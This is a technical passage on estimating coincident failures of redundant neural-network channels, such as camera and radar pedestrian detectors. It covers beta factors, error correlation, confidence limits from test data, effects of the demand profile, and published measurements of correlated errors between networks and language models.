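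A majority vote among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27% if all three came from the same model. Even the best pair of models solved 97% of problems completely, while the strongest model alone solved 98% of those for which its programs had passed a basic screening. Programs with different failure patterns sometimes shared the same mistake. On one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 failure patterns among 34 partly correct programs, most of which had the same underlying flaw.

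Mixing human and model authors worked better. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared thousands of old contest entries with programs from 14 language models on three problems. One problem asks for the largest value of a quantity over the range between two given numbers. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, people's programs failed about 43% of the time and commercial models' programs about 2.5%. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests, which suggests that many people assumed the numbers would arrive in ascending order and that the commercial models mostly did not.

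As Littlewood and Miller's model predicts, mixed pairs benefited from these different difficulty functions. For this problem, in pools where the average program fails once in 10,000 tests, pairing two human-written programs improved reliability by a factor of 168, and pairing two model-written ones by a factor of 3,344. Pairing one of each improved it by a factor of 6,342, compared with 10,000 if failures were independent. In some pools, mixed pairs did better than independence would predict. On another problem, at one failure in 100,000 tests, the mixed pair again did best but improved reliability by a factor of only 407, when independence would have given 100,000. Almeida and colleagues obtained these reliable pools by discarding the worst programs, and caution that a single remaining type of fault can then dominate the result.

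### From programmers to training runs

Eckhardt and Lee's derivation applies whether or not the versions are programs, as long as a process draws them at random and independently of each other, and the demand profile is stable.

A training procedure is such a process. The developer fixes the architecture, objective and code. A random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and the data are a sample of the recordings the developer could have collected. Each run produces a different network, and θ(x) is the proportion of these networks that fail on x. Two procedures that use different architectures or sensors each have their own difficulty function, as in Littlewood and Miller's model.

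The model's population of versions is easier to sample for networks than for hand-written programs. Nobody can hire a thousand teams to write the same program, but a developer can train 20 small networks, run them all on the same labelled images and count how many fail on each. The result for a single image is rough, since an image with a θ of 0.055 will usually cause none, one or two of the 20 to fail. Averages over many images are much more precise, provided that the developer estimates E[θ²] by counting pairs of networks that fail together. Squaring each image's observed failure rate would treat chance variation as variation in difficulty. In the pedestrian example, with 20 networks, it would give about 80 joint failures per million instead of 32.

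The most obvious objection is that the draws are rarely independent, because both networks usually learn from the same data. The model can accommodate this. Let θ_D(x) be the proportion of networks trained on data set D that fail on x. Two networks that share D but have different seeds both fail on x with probability θ_D(x)². Averaging over the data sets that the developer might have collected gives

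P(both fail on x) = θ(x)² + the variance of θ_D(x) between data sets.

Sharing data therefore adds a second variance to the first. Suppose half of possible data sets contain few examples of mostly hidden pedestrians, and networks trained on them miss 10% of such people. The other half contain many examples, and networks trained on those miss 1%. The average is still 5.5%, as in the first table. Two networks with separately collected data fail together on 31.7 demands per million, but two that share a data set fail together on 51.9. A developer who trains 20 networks on one data set can estimate θ_D for that set but cannot tell how much the result would differ with another. The same applies to a shared pretrained backbone, which few developers could afford to train more than once.

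A changing demand profile is harder to handle. As with the shock models, developers can recalculate the averages if they know the new shares. If pedestrians who are mostly hidden rise from 1% to 3% of demands, replacing some of those in full view, a single version's failures roughly double to 2,098 per million, and joint failures almost triple to 92 per million. But if the new demands include something absent from the test set, such as an unfamiliar type of vehicle, developers have no estimate of θ for it.

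Even with perfect data, E[θ²] describes the average pair that a process would produce, and the particular pair in a vehicle may differ from that average. Among Knight and Leveson's versions, some pairs never failed together in a million cases, while one pair did so 325 times. To find out how often a vehicle's two networks fail together, its developers must test both on the same demands.

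## What a beta factor means for a learned channel

When two channels are tested on the same demands, each demand falls into one of four groups: both channels fail, only A fails, only B fails, or neither fails. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* gives enough detail to calculate the size of each group for two small networks that read handwritten letters. The networks failed on an average of 10.4% of letters, and their error correlation was 0.58. If they are equally reliable, both fail on 649 of every 10,000 letters, each fails alone on 391, and neither fails on 8,569.

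Four numbers can describe this overlap. Network A fails on 1,040 letters and B fails on 649 of those, so the conditional probability that B fails given that A failed is 0.62. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 108 letters, so the ratio of actual to expected joint failures is 6.0. The error correlation, ρ, is 0.58. The beta factor, or share of failures with a common cause, is 0.61. The conditional probability, correlation and beta factor are close for this pair, but they can differ widely for others, so they are not interchangeable.

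### Converting between the four

Let p be the failure probability of each channel and J the probability that both fail. A failure indicator equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The product of the two indicators equals 1 only when both channels fail, so their covariance is J − p². Since ρ is the covariance divided by the variance,

J = p² + ρp(1 − p).

For the letter networks this is 0.0108 + 0.0540, or about 6.5%, compared with 1.1% under independence. Dividing J by p gives the conditional failure probability, and dividing it by p² gives its ratio to the value under independence.

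When p is small, J is roughly ρp + p², which closely resembles the beta-factor formula. The two formulas differ more as p grows. Solving the beta-factor model for β, with the correction for overlap included, gives

β = ρ / (1 − p(1 − ρ)).

The denominator is the probability that B works given that A works. It is close to 1 for reliable channels, which makes β and ρ nearly equal. For the letter networks, it is 0.956. The same paper's networks for classifying small photographs of animals and machines fail on a third of images, and the gap between β and ρ is larger for them.

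| Pair of channels | p | ρ | β | B fails, given that A failed | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Hardware with a β of 5% | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 51 |
| Letter networks | 0.104 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 6.0 |
| Photograph networks | 0.337 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

The ratio is the easiest of these to misread. It is highest for the hardware pair, where the second channel makes the system about 20 times safer, and much lower for the photograph networks, where the gain is only 1.3 times. The ratio cannot exceed 1/p, so it is always low for unreliable channels.

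Published correlations also need checking before they go into the formula for J, because some are correlations between the hidden scores that determine whether tests pass, rather than between the pass/fail outcomes. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) warns against confusing the two. In its model, when half the outcomes are passes, a correlation of 0.5 between hidden scores produces a correlation of one third between outcomes.

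### What the fitted value assumes

The formula for β assumes that a shared cause always fails both channels and that all other failures are independent. Under these assumptions, 631 of the letter networks' 649 joint failures come from shared causes and the other 18 are coincidences. The counts alone aren't enough to check this split.

A different explanation fits these figures equally well. Suppose one letter in six is hard to read, and each network independently fails on 62% of the hard letters and never on the rest. Each network would still fail on 10.4% of letters, and both would fail on 6.5%, yet no letter would be certain to make both fail. As with the shock models, the two explanations give different predictions for a third network. All three networks would fail on 6.3% of letters under the fitted β, but on 4.0% under the hard-letter explanation.

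A β calculated from test results is therefore an equivalent value that would reproduce the joint failures if the model were true. An engineer would have to examine the failures and identify their causes before claiming that 61% of them really have a common cause.

### Unequal channels

If the channels fail with different probabilities p_A and p_B, the formula becomes

J = p_A × p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)).

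Two channels cannot fail together more often than the better one fails, so ρ has a ceiling below 1 when their failure rates differ. Suppose A fails on 1% of demands and B on 10%. If B fails every time A does, adding B to A in a one-out-of-two system does not reduce the failure rate, but ρ is only 0.30.

This effect can reverse a comparison. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an example with language models on retail and financial tasks. The study paired one model with a weaker model from the same company, then with a model from another company, and gave each pair 6,000 tasks. The weaker partner failed on 97% of the tasks that the first model failed, and the other partner on 87%. The pair with the weaker partner nevertheless had the lower correlation, 0.75 compared with 0.82, because the weaker partner also failed alone on 757 tasks, compared with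 225 for the other partner. That pair also failed together more often, on 38% of tasks compared with 33%. Some of these joint failures may have been cascading failures, since the second model worked from the first one's output.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer to compare pairs by the odds ratio, (both fail × neither fails) / (only A fails × only B fails), which is less sensitive to differences in the failure rates. They found no significant difference between the two pairs on this measure. The odds ratio is therefore useful for testing whether a new partner changed the association, but an analyst also needs the failure rates to calculate joint failures.

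When channels fail at different rates, the analyst must also choose which channel's failures β is a fraction of. In the earlier example, a shared cause that strikes on 0.5% of demands would account for half of A's failures but only 5% of B's. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) defines the shared part as a fraction of the best channel's failure probability, and applies this definition to three language models that extract hazard statements from chemical records and vote on the result. Raising the fraction from 0 to 1 increased the upper estimate of system failure probability only from 6.1% to 7.1%, and the lower estimate stayed at about 3.5%.

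Dependence could still be harmful despite that small change. The best model rarely failed, so any fraction of its failures had to be small. Most estimated system failures came from the two weaker models failing together, and the fraction would not include a cause that affected only those two.

### Different models and different inputs

Learned channels can differ in their models, their inputs or both. *N-version machine learning models for safety critical systems* (Machida, 2019) defines a separate measure for each kind of difference. Let two models fail with probabilities f₁ and f₂, where f₁ ≤ f₂.

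For two models that receive the same input, α is the share of the better model's errors on which the other model is also wrong. For one model that receives two inputs, such as images of one traffic light from two cameras, β₁ is the probability that the model is wrong about the second input given that it was wrong about the first. Despite its symbol, β₁ is a conditional failure probability, not a beta factor. When the two inputs are independent, β₁ equals f₁, whereas a beta factor would be zero.

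| Arrangement | Probability that both channels fail | With f₁ = f₂ = 0.2, α = 0.5 and β₁ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, one input | αf₁ | 10.0% |
| One model, two inputs | β₁f₁ | 8.0% |
| Two models, two inputs | f₁ × [β₁α + (1 − β₁)(f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁)] | 5.5% |

The third formula assumes the first model is wrong about the first input. With probability β₁, the first model would also get the second input wrong, in which case the second model fails on it with probability α. Otherwise the second model fails at its rate on inputs that the first model gets right, which is the fraction at the end. Machida also prints a shorter version, which gives 6.0% here but does not follow from the derivation.

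Comparing the first and third formulas shows that separate inputs help only if α is greater than f₂, meaning that the models tend to fail on the same inputs. If the models never failed on the same input, a shared input would produce no joint failures, while separate inputs would produce them on 3% of demands in this example.

The third formula is probably optimistic for cameras on one car. It assumes that when the first model would fail on both images, the second model is no more likely to fail than on any other image where the first fails. But if a model fails on two views of one pedestrian, the pedestrian is probably hard to see, which makes the second model more likely to fail too. The formulas also assume that a model is equally reliable on both inputs, which is doubtful if one camera has a worse view.

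### What counts as a failure

A classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector can find one pedestrian and miss another. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, show how much the definition of failure matters. Using images from a driving simulator, they added either a second camera or a second model to a YOLOv8n detector. They then measured how often both channels failed, first counting an image as a failure if it contained any error, and then averaging the share of objects in each image that were wrong. Both missed objects and phantom objects counted as errors.

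| Second channel | Both fail, by image | Both fail, by object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n with a camera 30 cm to the left | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| A different model, RT-DETR, with the same image | 29.0% | 9.6% |

A second camera helps slightly more than a second model when joint failures are counted by image, though neither helps much. The second model halves joint failures when they are counted by object. The results differ because the two detectors often erred in the same image but on different objects. If one misses a pedestrian and the other misses a bicycle, the image counts as a joint failure even though the pair has found both.

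For a braking system, the relevant count is how often both channels miss the same object in the car's path, and neither of these counts quite measures that. If the system compares its channels, it also matters whether their errors are identical. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this for multiple-choice questions as the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong. That rate helps predict whether a comparison would reveal the error, but it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

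### The demand profile

Suppose two networks each fail on 1% of demands by day and 20% at night, and their failures are independent within each condition. Changing only the share of night driving gives the following results.

| Demands at night | Each network fails | Both fail | Fitted β | B fails, given that A failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0% | 1% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.09% | 5% | 7% |
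| 10% | 2.9% | 0.41% | 12% | 14% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 11% | 19% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 20% |

Joint failures increase throughout, but β rises and then returns to zero. β measures how far joint failures exceed the rate expected if the channels failed independently, and here, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, that excess comes only from mixing easy and hard demands. An engineer who judged the pair by β alone would rate it as good at night as by day, although it fails 400 times as often at night.

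Correlation can also differ between groups of real inputs. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, the letter networks' error correlation was 1.0 on the eighth of letters classified with the most certainty and 0.27 on the eighth classified with the least. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that dependence between the same AI judges can differ between cases they should approve and cases they should reject. By analogy, two pedestrian detectors could share most of their missed pedestrians but few of their false alarms, or the reverse. Tunctürk and colleagues allow for such differences by setting a separate shared fraction for each class of demand and weighting the results by the demand profile.

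A rare condition can cause most joint failures while hardly changing β. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, a software fault that stops both once in 100,000 demands raises β from zero to only 1% but makes joint failures 11 times as frequent, as the earlier table of beta factors shows. A test of 10,000 demands would miss this fault about 90% of the time. Replaying recorded images on an office computer might never trigger it if the fault occurs only on the vehicle's own processor.

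### What a safety analysis should report

The most useful figure is the probability of joint failure, because a safety target for a one-out-of-two system limits that probability. It should come with the four counts from the test, the definition of failure and the demand profile. Readers can then calculate the conditional probability, the correlation or β from the counts. Separate counts for each important class of demand let them recalculate the result when the profile changes. The counts also show how much evidence there is, which determines the confidence limits. The Laboratory for System Dependability's web page *N-version Machine Learning System* gives an example in which a network misread three of 980 handwritten zeros and two other models misread two of the same three. The resulting fraction of two thirds suggests strong dependence but is based on only three failures.

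Some reliability software accepts dependence only as a β. An analyst can then use the fitted value if they state the failure probability and demand profile behind it and recalculate it whenever a model changes. Copying a generic hardware value would be much riskier. Lagos and Ávila treat 5% as realistic for hardware, 20% as a sign of poor separation and 50% as a stressed scenario. The β for the letter networks exceeds 50%, although the networks had different architectures and separate training data.

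It also makes little sense to list a β for "camera networks" the way a handbook might list one for pressure sensors. Even for hardware, Bao and colleagues assign each β to a group of components that share something, not to a single component. For the learned channel YOLOv8n, the share of errors that remained depended on the second channel. Counted by object, it was about 80% with another copy that had its own camera, but only about 50% with RT-DETR. Both figures come from one simulated town and could differ on other roads.

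## Estimating coincident failure from test data

Developers can obtain the four counts by running both channels on the same labelled demands. Joint failure is usually the rarest of the four outcomes, and a good pair of channels may produce none in a test of practical size. Developers then have to calculate an upper bound on the probability of joint failure.

### The procedure

1. Define a demand and a failure before anyone sees the results.
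2. Run both channels on the same demands, with the compiled models and processors that the vehicle will use.
3. Count the four outcomes separately for each operating condition, such as day and night.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the probability of joint failure in each condition.
5. Multiply each limit by the condition's share of the demand profile and add the results.

The definition in step 1 should match what the vehicle does with a channel's output. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) points out that driver-assistance systems typically react only to objects that persist over several measurement cycles. An error that lasts one cycle is therefore usually harmless, so the paper counts runs of consecutive errors rather than single errors. For two braking channels, a joint failure could mean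 that neither reports a pedestrian in time for the car to stop.

Separate tests of the two channels cannot replace step 2. If one channel fails on 1% of demands and the other on 2%, they might fail together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of demands.

Suppose a team tests a camera network and a radar network on 40,000 encounters with pedestrians and gets these invented results.

| Condition | Demands | Both fail | Only camera fails | Only radar fails | Neither fails |
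|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 30,000 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 29,910 |
| Night | 10,000 | 4 | 96 | 46 | 9,854 |

At night the channels fail together 400 times per million. If the channels failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number of joint failures in this test would be about 0.5, and the probability of four or more would be less than 1 in 500. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but with so few cases the team should first check that the labels are right.

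On the road, 10% of demands occur at night, compared with 25% in the test. Weighting the test failure rates by road use gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 400, or 40 joint failures per million demands. Pooling all 40,000 test demands without weighting gives 100 per million.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper limit is the joint failure probability at which a test would produce as few joint failures as were observed, or fewer, only 5% of the time. For zero failures in n demands, it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3.0/n. For one, two and four failures, the limits are about 4.7/n, 6.3/n and 9.2/n.

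Combining the limits for two conditions requires each to be slightly wider, because either limit could be wrong. If each holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold with at least 95%. The numerators rise to 3.7 for zero failures and 10.2 for four, so the limits are 123 per million by day and 1,024 per million at night. Weighted by the demand profile, they add up to 213 per million, about five times the estimate. Slightly more than half of that total comes from the daytime, when the channels never failed together in testing.

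The absence of joint failures in the daytime data is also only weak evidence of independence. At the observed failure rates, independent channels would have failed together 0.06 times on average, and channels with an error correlation of 0.01 would have done so about 0.5 times, so zero was the most likely result in both cases. The 95% upper limit on the joint failure rate from the daytime data alone is 100 per million, which would allow a correlation of up to about 0.07.

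These limits are valid only if the team fixed the size of the test in advance, as Berk and colleagues advise. Suppose a team plans a test just long enough to pass with zero joint failures, sees one joint failure, and extends the test to the length that allows one. A system exactly at the tolerated limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a different kind of certificate that remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop.

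### Proving that the correlation is low

Let p_tol be the tolerated probability of system failure. A direct test of the system needs 3.0/p_tol demands. Testing two independent channels separately takes far fewer, because each channel only needs a failure probability below √p_tol.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how much of this saving in test data remains when errors are correlated. For reliable channels, a correlation of 0.01 has nearly the same effect as a beta factor of 1%, so the second channel makes the system at most about 100 times safer. The saving is therefore also limited to a factor of about 100. It falls to about 40 if each channel has its own test set and the two claims share the 5% risk of error.

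They apply this to fatal accidents on German roads, using a lower estimate of 250 million kilometres driven per fatal accident for human drivers. Their most favourable case requires a tenfold improvement on human drivers, allots half of the tolerated risk to perception, and needs one labelled frame every 10 metres. The requirements below assume five minutes of labelling per frame at the German minimum wage.

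| What the developer tests | Labelled frames | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million | €40 million |

The calculation treats each kilometre as one trial. If each frame were a trial instead, failures on different frames of the same kilometre would no longer count as joint failures, and the requirement for independent channels would fall to about 5 million frames. The definition of a demand can therefore change the answer tenfold.

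To claim the full saving, the developer must show that ρ is no larger than about √p_tol. Even if the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N demands has a standard error of about 1/√N. The developer therefore needs z/√N ≤ √p_tol, where z is set by the required confidence, and so

N ≈ z²/p_tol.

For one-sided 95% confidence, z² is 2.7, so showing that the correlation is low enough takes 2.7/p_tol demands, almost as many as the 3.0/p_tol needed to test the whole system directly.

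The standard error used here is a large-sample approximation and can mislead when failures are rare, but simple counting leads to much the same conclusion. Suppose two channels, A and B, each fail once in 10,000 demands, and the developer wants to show that ρ is below 0.01. For such rare failures, ρ is close to the probability that B fails when A has failed. To show that this probability is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 failures of A, none of them shared by B, which takes about 3 million demands. With that many demands, the developer could show directly that the channels fail together less than once in a million demands. Under the approximation, only 27,000 demands would have seemed necessary, and A would fail about three times in that many.

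A developer who has run the larger test no longer needs the correlation. Greatly reducing the amount of testing requires an assumption or some other kind of evidence.

Testing could concentrate on difficult demands. In the earlier example of hidden pedestrians, 1% of demands accounted for 95% of joint failures. Testing mainly those demands would save a lot of labelling, but only if the other 99% are easy. Gottschalk and colleagues decline to assume this, because cars on autopilot have had fatal accidents in situations that people would not have considered dangerous.

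### Treating the correlation as an input

Berk and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to plan tests of automotive sensors. Before the test, the analyst represents uncertainty about a sensor's error rate as a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After x errors in t hours, the updated distribution is also gamma, with parameters a + x and b + t. The analyst uses it to calculate the probability that the error rate is below the target.

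If the sensor runs for 19.2 million hours without an error, there is a 95% probability that it meets a target of one error in 10 million hours. A classical test would need 30 million error-free hours. The difference comes entirely from the prior distribution. Berk and colleagues set a to 0.5 and b to zero, a standard choice when nothing is known beforehand. Setting a to 1 instead gives the classical result.

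They then consider three identical sensors that decide by majority vote. They model dependence with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each sensor's failure probability varies from demand to demand according to a beta distribution. This is Eckhardt and Lee's model with an assumed shape for the difficulty function. For correlations below 0.01, where this model causes numerical problems, they use another model of correlated errors.

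The table shows how long each sensor must run without an error for the three together to meet the same target. The figures for correlations of 0, 0.0001 and 1 come from the paper. The other two come from applying the beta-binomial model to a correlation of 0.01 and to the letter networks' correlation of 0.58.

| Error correlation | Hours without an error, per sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
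| 0.01 | about 570,000 |
| 0.58 | about 17 million |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

The method calculates a test length from an assumed correlation rather than estimating the correlation. Berk and colleagues expect that demonstrating a low correlation would take more testing than the sensors themselves need. They also assume that every sensor has the same error rate and every pair of sensors has the same correlation, which would be hard to defend for a camera, a radar and a lidar.

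In a later overview, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) expect sensors with different measuring principles to be only weakly dependent and call for research to test this. They note that the beta-binomial model cannot represent some extreme forms of dependence. An analyst could also use a prior distribution to express uncertainty about the correlation, but with few joint failures the prior would largely determine the answer, as it did for the rarest events in the alpha-factor model.

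### Estimation without reference truth

Because labelling is expensive, *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) examines whether error rates can be estimated from redundant sensors alone, without labels. If so, manufacturers could estimate them using data from cars driven by their owners.

The 2018 overview explains how the method works. At each moment, a chosen area around the car either contains an object or doesn't, and the analyst doesn't know which. Each sensor either reports an object or reports nothing, so n sensors can produce 2ⁿ patterns of reports. The analyst fits a statistical model to the observed frequencies of these patterns to estimate three sets of unknowns: how often an object is present, how often each sensor detects a real object or reports a false one, and how the sensors' errors depend on each other.

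Three sensors that each report whether an object is present can produce eight patterns of output. The pattern frequencies must add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. Even if the sensors' errors are independent, the model has seven unknowns: the share of time an object is present, and a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each sensor. Estimating these leaves no data to estimate dependence or check the model. Five sensors leave more data for both, since they give 31 independent frequencies and the model has 11 unknowns if errors are independent.

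However, extra data cannot reveal the joint failures that matter most for a braking system, those in which every sensor misses an object for the same reason. Suppose an object is present 10% of the time, and 2% of objects are invisible to all the sensors, which respond as they would to an empty road. Their output patterns will be the same as on a road where objects are present 9.8% of the time and none are invisible. A model of dependence may still estimate the rate of these shared misses, but the estimate follows from the model's assumptions about how they relate to misses by only some sensors.

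On simulated data, Berk and colleagues recovered the correct reliabilities when their model of the dependence was adequate. They say the main challenge is checking the model's adequacy without reference truth. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared the method's results for five real sensors with labels made by people and a high-resolution lidar. The estimates were of the right order of magnitude but did not match exactly.

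*Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to the Waymo dataset, a public collection of recordings from automated cars. The estimates of the sensors' reliabilities were close, but the results were not robust to the choice of parameters. A manufacturer without labels could not tell which parameters gave the close estimates. The method may help notice changes across a fleet or select recordings to label, but the evidence so far doesn't support using it to show that joint failures are rare.

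### Bounds without a dependence model

In a preprint, Bhardwaj and colleagues bound the probability of system failure without assuming a particular form of dependence between channels. They treat the probability of each of the 2^m combinations of success and failure across m channels as an unknown. They then use test data to compute exact confidence intervals for the failure rate of each channel and for the joint failure rates of pairs or larger groups. A linear program finds the smallest and largest system failure probabilities consistent with all the intervals.

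Individual failure rates alone are of little use, because they don't justify any credit for the second channel of a one-out-of-two system. Bhardwaj and colleagues study chains of language-model agents in which every stage must succeed. Four stages that each succeed 75% of the time could all succeed on 0% to 75% of tasks, depending on how their failures overlap.

Counting how often channels fail together narrows the range of possible system failure rates. Suppose three channels each fail on 1% of demands and each pair fails together on 0.1%. A two-out-of-three system then fails on between 0.1% and 0.3% of demands. The lower figure applies if every double failure is also a triple failure, and the higher one if triple failures never happen. If the channels failed independently, the rate would be 0.03%. In the preprint's data on a four-stage chain, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten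 narrowed the range by 86% and raised the guaranteed success rate from 25% to 41%.

For two channels tested together, the method adds nothing to the exact limit on joint failures, so it doesn't avoid the sample-size problem. It is more useful for larger groups, especially when no single test has included every channel.

A fitted model of dependence usually gives a narrower range, but if the model is wrong, collecting more data can make the result more misleading. In the letter networks example, the beta-factor model and the hard-letter explanation both matched the counts for two networks, but the first predicted that three networks would all fail on 6.3% of letters and the second predicted 4.0%. Suppose 6.3% is correct and an analyst fits the hard-letter model to data on pairs. With 100 letters, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0% to 8%, which includes the correct value. With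 10,000 letters, it would narrow to between 3.6% and 4.5% and exclude the correct value.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. The margin for sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the gap between the model and reality stays the same. With enough data, the interval lies entirely to one side of the true value, yet looks more trustworthy because it is narrow. The analyst needs a different measurement here, a count of how often all three networks fail together.

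### Correlated video frames

All the limits above assume independent demands, but consecutive video frames are not independent. Suppose a test of 30,000 frames contains no joint failures. Treating the frames as independent gives a limit of 100 joint failures per million frames. But if the recordings show 300 pedestrians for 100 frames each, the test contains only 300 encounters, and the limit is 1% of encounters.

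Survey statisticians express this loss of information as a design effect. For groups of m frames with correlation r between frames in the same group, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r. With 100 frames per pedestrian and an r of 0.5, it is about 50, so 30,000 frames carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. Estimating r requires observed failures, which may be scarce, so it is safer to count encounters instead of frames. Analysts often resample whole drives to allow for correlation, but this doesn't work with zero joint failures, since every resample also contains zero.

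Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 metres, but they describe this as an ad hoc choice. Berk and colleagues distinguish causes of error by how long they last. A low sun or a burst of rain may affect a sensor for a few seconds and produce a run of errors, which they count as one event. Weather that lasts for hours changes the error rate itself, so they treat it as an operating condition.

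### Reused test sets

A test set gradually becomes less reliable as developers use it to improve the channels. If they retrain the networks to handle the joint failures it revealed, a second test on the same demands will underestimate how often the channels fail together on the road.

Selection can cause the same problem even if nobody looks at individual cases. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of its camera network with the same radar, and every pair has a true joint failure rate of 100 per million demands. Over 30,000 demands, each pair has a 5% chance of showing no joint failures. If the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one pair showed none. The actual chance is probably lower because the versions tend to fail on similar demands, but it could still be far above 5%. If the team reported only the best pair, its claim of 95% confidence would then be unjustified.

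The simplest remedy is to keep a sealed set of recordings and use it once, for the final pair. Otherwise, the team can divide the permitted 5% error by the number of versions it tried. For 20 versions, this doubles the number of demands needed when there are no joint failures. Each later update to either channel needs fresh recordings or a further correction.

### Changes in the demand profile

The upper limit in the camera and radar example falls from 213 to 168 joint failures per million if 5% of demands occur at night instead of 10%, and rises to 393 if 30% do. A developer who is unsure of the profile can report the highest limit over a plausible range of profiles.

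Berk and colleagues divide the test time in proportion to how often each type of weather occurs. If snow accounts for 5% of driving, a test of 19.2 million hours would include 960,000 hours in snow. They can then pool the counts, but the result applies only to regions with similar weather.

Some conditions also reduce the number of working channels. In their 2018 overview, Berk and colleagues give the examples of cameras at night and lidars covered in dirt. They suggest calculating the failure probability separately for periods when the system effectively has three sensors and periods when it has two.

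Conditions missing from the test are the hardest to allow for. If one demand in 1,000 occurs in snow and the test contained no snow, the data are consistent with both channels failing on every demand in snow. The upper limit on coincident failures then rises by 1,000 per million demands, to more than five times its previous value. The developer can reduce this limit by testing in snow or by preventing the system from operating in snow.

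## Measured error correlation between neural networks

Researchers have compared the errors of neural networks that differ in random seed, architecture, training data or developer. Most of these studies used small image classifiers or language models answering multiple-choice questions, because both can be tested on thousands of labelled items with little compute. In nearly every comparison, the networks failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The reason is less clear, as is how far this result applies to channels that rarely fail.

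### Changing one thing at a time

Gottschalk and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments, training the letter and photograph networks used in the earlier examples. The letters came from EMNIST, a public set of handwritten characters, with 60,000 images for training, 20,000 for validation and 65,600 for testing. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images for training and validation and 10,000 for testing.

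Each network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, or three in an alternative architecture. The researchers varied whether the two networks in each pair shared their training images, architecture and initializer (the rule for drawing random starting weights). Pairs that did not share images trained on separate halves of the data. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times. The table gives five of the combinations.

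| What the two networks share | Letters: error correlation | Letters: average accuracy | Photographs: error correlation | Photographs: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, architecture, initializer | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Images, architecture | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.74 | 72.2% |
| Images, initializer | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Architecture, initializer | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
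| None of the three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

The networks in the first row differ only in chance events during training, such as their starting weights. These differences alone lower the correlation from 1 to about 0.7. Changing the architecture or the initializer as well has almost no further effect. Only separate training images clearly lower the correlation further, and even then a statistical test rejected independence for every combination.

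Gottschalk and colleagues say they trained every network on half of the images, so that pairs with shared images would have no advantage. Average accuracy should then be the same whether or not a network's partner saw the same half, but the accuracy columns show it six percentage points lower for photograph networks with separate images. The researchers note the loss but don't explain it. Some of the fall in correlation may come from the networks being weaker, since a weaker network makes additional errors that its partner may not share.

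Assuming that the two networks in each pair are equally reliable, letter networks fail together on 6.5% of letters whether or not they share images. Photograph networks fail together on 22.3% of photographs if they share images and on 25.9% if they don't. Choosing the pair with the lower correlation would therefore not have reduced joint failures on letters and would have increased them on photographs. For networks from one training procedure, the extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model to shared data predicts that sharing can only increase joint failures. The photograph result contradicts this prediction, which is another sign that the two groups of networks differed in more than whether they shared images.

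### Confident errors

Gottschalk and colleagues then asked whether the correlation disappeared among images of similar difficulty. If two networks fail together only because some images are harder than others, their failures should be independent among images that are equally hard. They used the entropy of the networks' outputs as a stand-in for difficulty. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one answer. They added the two networks' entropies for each image and sorted the images into eight groups of equal size. These are the correlations for pairs that shared nothing.

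| Group | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most certain) | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 8 (least certain) | 0.27 | 0.23 |

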